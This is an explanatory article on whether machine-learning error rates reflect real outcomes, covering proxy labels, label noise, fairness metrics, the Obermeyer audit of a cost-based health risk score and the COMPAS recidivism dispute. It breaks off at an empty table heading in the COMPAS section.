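# Whether measured error rates reflect the outcomes society cares about

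## What an error rate measures, and against what

An error rate is the share of cases in which a model's output differs from a recorded answer. Machine learning models are programs that find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases. Developers use error rates to compare models, and hospitals, courts, schools and public agencies look at the same figures when deciding whether to act on a model's output.

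A case's label is the answer recorded for it, such as "fraud" for a benefit claim, "dog" for a photograph or a diagnosis code for a patient. Many people call labels "ground truth", which presumes that they are correct. The target outcome is what a decision-maker wants to know or change, and the label is often only a proxy for it, a recorded quantity used in its place. The *Introduction* to a textbook on fairness and machine learning gives the examples of arrests used in place of crime, sales in place of job performance and grades in place of academic success. An error rate computed against a proxy measures how well the model predicts the proxy. It reflects how well the model predicts the target outcome only to the extent that the proxy and the outcome agree, which the calculation does not check.

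### Training data and test data

A developer usually splits one collection of labelled cases into training data and a test set. The model learns only from the training data, and the developer then scores it on the test set.

The data is split because a model can memorise the cases it trains on. A program that stored every training case with its label would make no errors on those cases and could still be useless on the next one. In *Model evaluation, model selection, and algorithm selection in machine learning*, Raschka raises this worry about a model that looks good on the data it learned from. Testing on unseen cases is the remedy.

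In symbols, take n test cases with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ. The measured error of a model f is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where, in the simplest version, ℓ equals 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The developer wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the cases that the same source could supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together make the measured error a sound estimate of the expected one. The test cases must have had no influence on the model, they must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

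Developers routinely reuse the same test set, which strains the condition of independence. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if they try many models on it and keep the one with the lowest error, that error will be too low, "sometimes substantially". Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues checked for this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which researchers competed for years. Recht's team rebuilt the test set using the original procedure and ran well-known models on the new photographs. The models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. The drop was also smaller for newer models, which damage from years of reuse would not easily explain, so Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two rounds of data collection.

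All of this concerns the gap between R̂ and R. Both formulas use the recorded label, so a bigger or fresher test set only brings the estimate closer to the error against that label. Suppose a clerk overlooks half of all fraud, and the training data and test set both come from the clerk's files. A model that reproduces the clerk's omissions will score well, and one that detects the overlooked fraud will be marked wrong for each such case. Testing on more of the clerk's files would not reveal the problem, because their labels have the same omissions.

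Even ordinary labelling mistakes visibly affect measured error rates. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and human checkers found that 54% of them were wrong. From this, the paper estimated an average error of 3.3% across the ten sets, and 6% in ImageNet's validation set. On the mislabelled cases, larger models did better than smaller ones when scored against the original labels, but worse when scored against corrected labels. The larger models had apparently learned patterns in the mistakes.

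### What the common measures count

Most measures in this field come from the confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of model prediction and recorded label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people have the outcome in question, and a model flags 300 of them along with 120 of the other 600.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome present | 300 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 400 |
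| Outcome absent | 120 (false positives) | 480 (true negatives) | 600 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, here 780 of 1,000, or 78%. It is easy to inflate when the outcome is rare. The chapter *Classification* in the same fairness textbook describes a program that predicts that no individual will have a fatal traffic accident next year. Its predictions are almost always correct, but they are useless for assessing risk.

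The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, 120 of 600, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, 100 of 400, or 25%. Its complement, the true positive rate, is 75%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, 300 of 420, or 71.4%. An investigator with 420 flagged files to open will care most about positive predictive value, while someone who has done nothing wrong has more reason to ask about the false positive rate.

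Many models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A higher threshold brings fewer false positives and more misses. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that three in ten people with a score of 0.3 turn out to have the outcome. A score can be calibrated for a whole population but badly off in a subgroup, and even a calibrated score does not establish what will happen to any one person.

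Measures of group fairness use the same quantities. Researchers have proposed dozens, which *Classification* reduces to three families. *Independence*, also known as demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. *Separation* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. *Sufficiency* requires that the same score go with the same average outcome in every group, which for a yes-or-no flag means equal predictive values. Computing independence takes only the flags and group memberships. The other two also need the label, and *Fair-OBNC* (2024) notes that fairness measures typically assume the labels are correct. *Classification* says that achieving equal error rates "does no good" if they are measured against an inadequate target.

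Independence is not generally the safer choice, even though it does not require labels. A company could satisfy it by hiring at the same rate from two groups, while choosing carefully among applicants from one and carelessly among applicants from the other.

### One model, two groups, two records

In this example, the table above describes group A, and the record contains all 400 of its positives. Group B also has 1,000 members, 400 of them positive, and the model again flags 300 of the positives and 120 of the 600 negatives. The only difference is that the record contains half of group B's positives, and a positive member's chance of being recorded does not depend on whether the model flagged them.

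So 200 of group B's positives are labeled correctly, and the other 200 are mislabeled as negatives. The model flagged 150 people in each set. An evaluator who trusts the labels counts 800 negatives in group B, 270 of them flagged.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 42% | 42% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 33.75% |
| Positive predictive value | 71.4% | 35.7% |
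| Accuracy | 78% | 68% |

The model treats the two groups identically, yet an audit would report that it wrongly flags innocent members of group B far more often and that a flag there is worth half as much. More generally, if the record contains a share r of the positives, the measured false positive rate is

(FP + (1 − r) × TP) / (N + (1 − r) × P),

where FP and TP are the true counts of false and true positives, and N and P the true numbers of negatives and positives. The measured predictive value is simply r times the real one. None of the figures in the table reveals r. A model that really was worse for group B could produce the same numbers under a perfect record, and an auditor needs outside knowledge of how the record came about to tell these situations apart.

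The measured false negative rate is still correct because the recorded half of the positives is a representative sample of all of them. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for the case in which every recorded positive is genuine and recording does not depend on the person's features. But if investigators looked only into flagged people, none of the 100 missed positives would enter the record, and the measured false negative rate would be zero.

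If a clerk instead flips one label in ten at random, in both groups and in both directions, measured accuracy falls from 78% to 72.4% and the measured false positive rate rises from 20% to 23.8% in both A and B. Both measured rates are wrong, but the comparison between the groups is right because the error is the same in each group and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Noise that differs by group does not cancel, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of the false gap more precise.

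Even when the noise is the same in every group, measured error rates can be compared reliably only if the groups are otherwise alike. A third group might have 200 actual positives instead of 400, but the same true error rates and the same half-complete record as group B. Its measured false positive rate would be 26.1%, compared with 33.75% in B, even though the true rate is the same in both.

Errors that differ between groups are common even in simple measurements. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of height on dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would give a precise but wrong estimate of the height difference between the sexes.

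Equalizing measured error rates across groups can make a model worse. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) construct a case in which one group has clean labels and a quarter of the other group's labels are wrong. They then require equal true positive rates on the recorded labels. The resulting model looks fair because it finds 50% of the recorded positives in each group. Measured against the true labels, it finds half of the positives in the clean group and two thirds in the other, and it does worse in both groups than separate models without the constraint.

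How much this matters in practice depends on how inaccurate real labels are. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed 14 standard datasets from fairness research and judged that 69% of them use a questionable proxy as the label. All 14 had at least one of three problems: a questionable proxy, outcomes missing for part of the population, or policies that shape the outcome. They also calculated how far small amounts of such error could move each fairness measure. Demographic parity moved least and equality of predictive values most, with the error rates in between. In one census dataset, having 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing was enough to raise the possible gap in error rates to its maximum. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual distortion may be much smaller, but an auditor who knows nothing more about the errors cannot rule out the worst case.

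In the two-group example, faulty labels affected only the scoring, but usually the model has learned from them too. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by changing positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the training data, leaving the test set unchanged. In a set of chest images, the gap between men and women in the true positive rate was 0.01 with the original labels, 0.09 after a fifth of the women's positive labels were flipped, and 0.48 after all of them were. In an employment dataset, the same treatment barely widened the gap. The effect was largest where other features revealed a person's group, since a model can then learn the bias as if it were a fact about the group. The effect could be measured only because the test labels did not have the same fault. If every positive label for women had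 been flipped there as well, the test set would have contained no women labelled as sick, and the women the model missed could not have been counted.

### Whether a label measures the right thing

Social scientists have long studied quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They call such a quantity a construct and the measure they record in its place its operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to measure, and reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that systematic error reduces validity and random error reduces reliability. Label bias is a systematic difference between the label and the target outcome, so it is a failure of validity.

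Jacobs and Wallach illustrate a failure of reliability with a model that rated New York teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave Tim Clifford, an experienced teacher, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Swings like that at least arouse suspicion, but a measure can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Insurers know health-care costs to the dollar, for example, yet those costs reflect access to care as well as need.

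No single test establishes validity, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that calls for several kinds of evidence. These include whether the measure covers everything that belongs to the concept, whether it agrees with trusted measures of the same thing, and whether it predicts related facts that were not used to build it. The last check differs from testing on an ordinary test set, where the model predicts more of the same label. Agreement between measures can mislead, since two crime-risk scores that both count arrests will tend to match even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

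*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies this to machine learning by splitting model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose or construct a recorded quantity Y to represent the target outcome Y*, which they cannot observe. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict Y from the available features. They can check the prediction step on held-out test data, but not the measurement step, because the data do not contain Y*. A developer who picks a convenient column as the label has still performed the measurement step, with the unstated assumption that Y equals Y*.

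Guerdan and colleagues use a causal framework to explain how labels are produced. In many settings an earlier human decision partly determines the label, and they distinguish five ways a label can misrepresent the outcome it stands for.

- *Outcome measurement error*: the proxy differs systematically from the target outcome, as when managers' reviews stand in for job performance.
- *Intervention effects*: the decision changed the outcome. Records of pupils who received tutoring do not show how they would have done without it.
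- *Selective labels*: the outcome exists only for people whom an earlier decision let through, as with repayment data for approved loans.
- *Selection bias*: earlier decisions favoured some kinds of people, who are then over-represented among the known outcomes.
- *Confounding*: something that the decision-maker saw and the model cannot see influenced both the decision and the outcome.

When a decision cannot affect the outcome, only measurement error remains. Many laboratory studies of people working with AI use decisions of this kind, such as judging the nutrients in a meal, and their results may transfer poorly to a hospital or a welfare office.

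Guerdan and colleagues also suggest ways to test the measurement step. One is to train a model on one proxy and see how well it predicts others, such as hospital admissions or foster placements in child welfare. Success is encouraging, but it proves less if the same flawed process produced all the proxies. Another is to calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion.

### From a score to a result in the world

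A low error rate benefits somebody only if every further step holds: the label, the sample, the decision, the use and the outcome. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the psychologist Michael Kane, who likened such steps to the spans of a bridge, which has to close if any one span fails.

A label can be wrong even when every record behind it is accurate. The British benefit system Universal Credit calculated claimants' monthly income from the wages they received within a one-month window. According to a Human Rights Watch investigation that Jacobs and Wallach describe, someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

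An error rate is misleading when the test sample differs from the people or places the model will be used on. Boston's Street Bump app detected potholes through the sensors in residents' phones. The *Introduction* cites the objection that such data depend on smartphone ownership, which was lower in poor districts and among the elderly. A model could find every pothole in a test set drawn from those reports and still send too few repair crews to areas where fewer people owned smartphones.

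A valid score does not by itself justify a particular use, because the decision rule also matters. A threshold of one half minimises the number of errors, but it is the best rule only if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, which is seldom true of a cancer diagnosis or a fraud inquiry. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the rule should be fair across subgroups and should not damage the system around it, as a standardised exam can by distorting what schools teach.

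The people who receive the output may follow it, override it or never look at it. They often know things that the model does not. For example, a doctor has this morning's test results, and a social worker has heard the caller's account on the phone. A doctor and model together can have a lower or higher error rate than the model alone, so measuring their joint error rate requires a test that includes doctors.

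The last step is the outcome itself. A correct warning helps only if somebody can act usefully on it, and that action may change the outcome the model predicts. The *Introduction* describes an early medical system that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk from pneumonia. The pattern was real, probably because asthmatic patients were more likely to receive hospital care. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of this pattern would have taken away the care that probably made them do well.

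Chouldechova and colleagues devised a thought experiment for finding such problems before anyone deploys a model, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend it under the name Oracle Test. The test is to ask what worries would remain if a model predicted the label perfectly. In group B, such a model would flag the 200 people whose outcome is in the record but not the other 200, and its measured error rate would be zero.

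## Health-care costs used in place of health needs

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to decide whom to offer them to. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used scores. Tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had the score's inputs and outputs, the quantity it predicts, and medical records of how the patients fared afterwards.

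### One score, two audits

The data came from insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Each year the software scored patients using their insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th, it sent their doctor a summary of their records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

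The score's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer had reasons for this choice. Sicker patients generally need and receive more care, insurers record what they pay, and a programme that exists partly to save money might do the most for patients who would otherwise cost the most. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

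Obermeyer and colleagues checked the score's calibration by race for two outcomes, cost and health. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

| Outcome, for patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

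The score was well calibrated for cost. Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than White patients with similar scores, so any error was small and to Black patients' disadvantage. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. At a given score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood measure of diabetes severity, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The paper calculates from earlier trials and long-term studies that gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

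The two audits disagree because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Average costs alone would have hidden this gap, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540) but were also much sicker (1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2). Less of their spending went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

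Obermeyer and colleagues point to several barriers that can keep even insured patients from getting care. These include transport, work and child care, which weigh more on poorer patients, as well as patients' trust in the health system and how it treats them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient whose care cost more.

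To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In this sample, that second figure means selecting roughly 12% of Black patients and 2% of White patients, compared with about 4% and 3% under the original score. The simulation measures how large the gap was at the threshold, and a hospital that changed the label should expect a smaller shift. The simulation used illnesses from the same year the score was meant to predict, which no real model could know in advance. It also swapped patients only across racial lines, and never replaced a healthier White patient with a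 sicker White one.

### The same patients with three different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, on two thirds of the data and without race as an input. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. In the remaining third, they took the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest and calculated what share of each outcome those patients accounted for.

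| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper calls the models' performance "notably similar", and the first and third performed almost equally on avoidable cost. However, the third model's top group had about 40% more of the year's active illness than the first model's. The Black share of the top group varied most, almost doubling from the first model to the third.

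Each model also did best on the label it was trained on, so comparing the models on held-out data could not settle which label to use. Choosing the label is part of what Guerdan and colleagues call the measurement step, and in this case the choice determined which patients got the nurses.

### What doctors and the manufacturer changed

The score did not enrol patients automatically, so doctors could have corrected for its bias. Among the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a simulation that picked patients at random within each percentile of the score, using that percentile's actual enrolment rate, and found that 18.3% would have been Black. They credit doctors with redressing "a small part" of the bias, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83). Choosing the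 patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors such as which practice a patient attended, so these figures do not isolate the effect of doctors' judgement.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This small technical change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. However, some improvement was to be expected, because the gap was still measured by counting recorded conditions and the new label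 was built to reflect health.

The product was Impact Pro, made by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. When regulators took up the matter, the company replied that the cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was one of many elements in selecting patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. This hospital's enrolment figures give that defence little support. When announcing its support for a kidney-function equation that does not use race, UnitedHealth Group (2021) described a working group that reviewed clinical algorithms for bias.

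### Recorded illness is a proxy too

The second audit replaced recorded costs with a count of recorded chronic conditions. A condition is counted only once it has been diagnosed, and diagnosis, like cost, depends on access to care.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out when a second proxy can expose a fault in the first. Let Y be a patient's true need, A the patient's group, and Y₁ a recorded quantity that need helps to produce. They call Y₁ unbiased if

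Y₁ ⊥ A | Y,

which means that once need is known, the group gives no further information about the record. Cost fails this condition, since equally sick patients cost different amounts depending on race. If a proxy does satisfy it, and a score is miscalibrated between groups against that proxy, then the score is also miscalibrated against true need. The reverse needs more assumptions, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference.

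Obermeyer's conclusion depends on whether doctors record illness equally well in Black and White patients. The true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 chronic conditions if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, and narrower if they miss more in White patients.

Diagnosis records can miss many people whose blood tests fall in the range for a disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used data from the UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from all its participants when they joined, whether or not a doctor had chosen to test them. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with results in the diabetes range had no earlier diagnosis or treatment on record, as did 32% of those with reduced kidney function and 62% of those in the anaemia range. Some of these results were borderline or temporary, and a doctor could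 reasonably leave them unrecorded. Of the people with anaemia-range results who still had no record at a repeat assessment some years later, only 26% were still in that range.

Missing diagnoses differed between white and non-white participants, and the direction of the difference depended on the condition. Among participants in the anaemia range, 57% of non-white people already had a recorded diagnosis when they joined, compared with 36% of white people. Doctors also later recognised anaemia more often in non-white participants, which differences in severity did not explain. But doctors were slower to recognise diabetes in non-white participants, after adjustment for other characteristics. These are British patients under a different health system, so the figures cannot be used to correct the American ones, but they show that missing diagnoses do not always make the disadvantaged group look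 healthier.

Jeong and colleagues also measured how gaps in the record affect models that choose which undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on blood results. Of the anaemia models trained on different labels, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood was already in the anaemia range, so a developer who chose by accuracy on future medical records would have picked the model least able to find them.

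Obermeyer's team partly addressed this problem with clinical measurements, which don't require a diagnosis code. At a given score, Black patients were less healthy on blood pressure, diabetes severity, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Laboratory results are also selective, because they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests. Still, only an unusual pattern of testing would make Black patients appear less healthy on all five measures. The direction of the bias therefore seems secure, but its exact size is much less certain.

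A patient's need also differs from how much they would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and the study adopted that assumption without testing it. Predicting benefit directly has its own label problems. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a lung-cancer model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Because Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly for social reasons such as income, the model may predict that they would gain less.

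Heart disease is another example. The Framingham score, an early risk score, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. It could predict coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients and still understate their overall cardiovascular risk. A more recent set of equations from the American Heart Association includes heart failure.

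Even when the label is good, the size of a calibration gap does not show how much harm it does. Coots and colleagues built two simple diabetes models from a national survey of about 18,000 people, using a label that combined a blood test with any earlier diagnosis. The model without race was badly miscalibrated for several groups. But adding race changed the screening advice for only 6% of people, most of them near the threshold where screening does about as much good as harm. This raised the estimated benefit of the whole policy by 0.2%. The calculation assumes simple, fixed costs and benefits. Anyone who needs a diabetes test can have one, but a care management programme has a limited number of places, so a patient ranked too low may lose one to somebody healthier.

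### The case for predicting cost

If a health system's only aim is to find the patients who will spend the most, cost is the target outcome rather than a proxy. Even then, total cost was a questionable choice. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on things like primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would be a better financial target. In the label experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured more of it than the total-cost model did, and also selected more Black patients.

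A stronger argument for using cost is that it gives different illnesses different weights, while a simple count treats an underactive thyroid the same as heart failure. When Obermeyer and colleagues controlled for which illnesses patients had as well as how many, the racial gap in cost shrank from $1,801 to $1,144. Differences in the type of illness therefore accounted for more than a third of the original gap. A cheaper illness is not always a milder one, but adjusting only for the number of illnesses probably overstates how differently the health system treated equally sick patients.

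Not every cost-based score shows the same gap. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) repeated the health audit on two scores that their own firm, Milliman, sells for use in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. They compared 135,247 Black patients with an equal number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, White patients had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients had 21.5. In the other model, both groups averaged 22.1, and the average predicted cost was within 0.2% of the average actual cost for each group.

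This is evidence against the 2019 paper's strongest claim, that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". The claim holds where equally sick patients have different costs, and the size of that difference can vary with the population and how illness is measured. Rode and Leida credit their models' design, which ignores past spending and makes little use of past procedures. Other researchers have used data from the Obermeyer study to examine the general idea that leaving out inputs can help when a label is biased.

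The Milliman audit is weaker evidence than the 2019 one, partly because the vendor carried it out. It also counted conditions from insurance claims and had no clinical measurements to compare them with. Rode and Leida acknowledge that it misses undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had more of these, the two groups could have the same number of recorded conditions but differ in health.

### Newer audits and the rules that apply

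*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a measure meant to catch a bad label before anyone builds a full model around it. AEquity is based on how readily a model can learn each candidate label for each group. The study used it to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital could run such a check cheaply, but it would first have to think of a suitable label, and the check can only compare labels that somebody has recorded.

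American law on these scores includes a 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act, which has a section on discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises the duty as taking steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using AI and similar tools. Cary and co-authors reviewed 109 articles on bias in clinical algorithms and found no agreement on a single best practice for meeting the requirements of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). After a court struck down the gender-identity provisions of the 2024 rule, HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

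KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the same department that narrows another route. The rule concerns Title VI, the civil-rights provision on race and national origin in federally funded programmes. The department will no longer determine discrimination there using disparate impact, the unequal effect of a practice whatever its intent. This matters for a case like this one because the score did not take race as an input and its developer chose a label that was standard in the industry, so the evidence against it consisted almost entirely of its effects.

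In testimony to Congress in December 2025, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) argued for a simpler kind of regulation, in which the Food and Drug Administration would judge medical AI by how well it predicts in representative data that it has not seen before. The testimony frames the test as "Does AI predict what it says it does?" The 2019 score would pass if its developer claimed that it forecast cost, which is how UnitedHealth defended it. It would fail if the developer claimed that it forecast health needs, but a regulator would discover this only by testing the score against a measure of health as well as against its own label. A footnote adds that learning how a tool affects patients' health in practice takes a randomised trial.

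## Arrests used in place of crimes

Courts and prisons use risk scores to estimate whether a person will reoffend, and developers train and test these scores on later arrests, convictions or prison terms. A person who reoffends but is never caught by police appears in the data as someone who did not reoffend. Obermeyer and colleagues could check a cost score against blood tests, but no equivalent check is possible for crime because no record lists everyone who committed one.

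The best-known of these scores is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the American company Northpointe, now called Equivant. It became the standard example in research on algorithmic fairness after a dispute in 2016.

### The dispute over COMPAS

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, describes a test of the score in Broward County, Florida, where officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They looked for a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica treated every higher score as a flag.

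| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 505 | 1,369 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 461 | 532 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 349 | 805 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 1,139 | 990 |
| Rearrest rate | 39.4% | 51.4% |
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 44.8% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 59.1% | 63.0% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS tool was biased. Among people who were not arrested again, it had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Among those who were, it had failed to flag White defendants far more often than Black ones.

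Northpointe answered that a flag was about equally predictive in both groups, since 59% of flagged White defendants and 63% of flagged Black defendants were arrested again. Its researchers called this predictive parity. The AUC was also roughly 0.69 in each group. A separate group of critics tested calibration and found that race did not add significantly to the prediction once they accounted for a person's score. Fairness researchers call ProPublica's criterion separation and Northpointe's sufficiency.

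### Why no imperfect score could satisfy both

Both sides had their arithmetic right, and a short calculation shows why they could not both be satisfied. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of positive predictive value (PPV). Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

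FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this relation to prove the incompatibility. If two groups have different values of p but the same predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a score whose flags are never wrong, which makes the middle term zero in both groups.

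Suppose a score had a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both White and Black defendants in Broward County. Its false positive rate would be 26% for White defendants and 42% for Black defendants, only because their rearrest rates were 39.4% and 51.4%. That difference is most of the gap ProPublica found. Other researchers proved a similar result for calibrated scores.

The p in the formula was a rate of rearrest, although many people read the unequal error rates as a by-product of unequal reoffending that would disappear if both groups reoffended equally. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that started the dispute, switches from reoffending to arrest within a sentence: "Of those deemed likely to re-offend, 61 percent were arrested". Northpointe's reply disagreed with the article about which error rate mattered, but it also counted errors against arrests.

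### Counting reoffenders whom police never caught

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) works out how far the true error rates could lie from the measured ones. It starts from the recorded confusion matrix, written as shares of all defendants in a group. The shares with no new arrest are p₀₀ (not flagged by the score) and p₀₁ (flagged), and the shares with a new arrest are p₁₀ (not flagged) and p₁₁ (flagged). Some people with no new arrest reoffended anyway. They make up a share α of the whole group, which is the sum of α₀ (not flagged) and α₁ (flagged). Moving these hidden reoffenders into the row with the people who had a new arrest gives the true matrix.

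| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | p₀₀ − α₀ | p₀₁ − α₁ |
| Reoffended | p₁₀ + α₀ | p₁₁ + α₁ |

The true rates, marked with a star, follow directly:

FPR\* = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

FNR\* = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α).

For a given α, the denominators are fixed, and the only unknown is how many of the hidden reoffenders the score flagged. Both rates are lowest if it flagged all of them (α₁ = α) and highest if it flagged none (α₁ = 0), so

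(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR\* ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR\* ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α).

For White defendants in Broward County, p₀₀ is 0.464, p₀₁ is 0.142, p₁₀ is 0.188 and p₁₁ is 0.206. To test the claim that equal reoffending would make the disparities disappear, the paper sets α at 0.12, which would raise the White reoffending rate from 39.4% to the 51.4% recorded for Black defendants. This value of α corresponds to about 294 hidden reoffenders among 2,454 White defendants. The true false positive rate for White defendants would then lie between 4.6% and 29.2%, and the true false negative rate between 36.6% and 59.9%.

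| Share of hidden White reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
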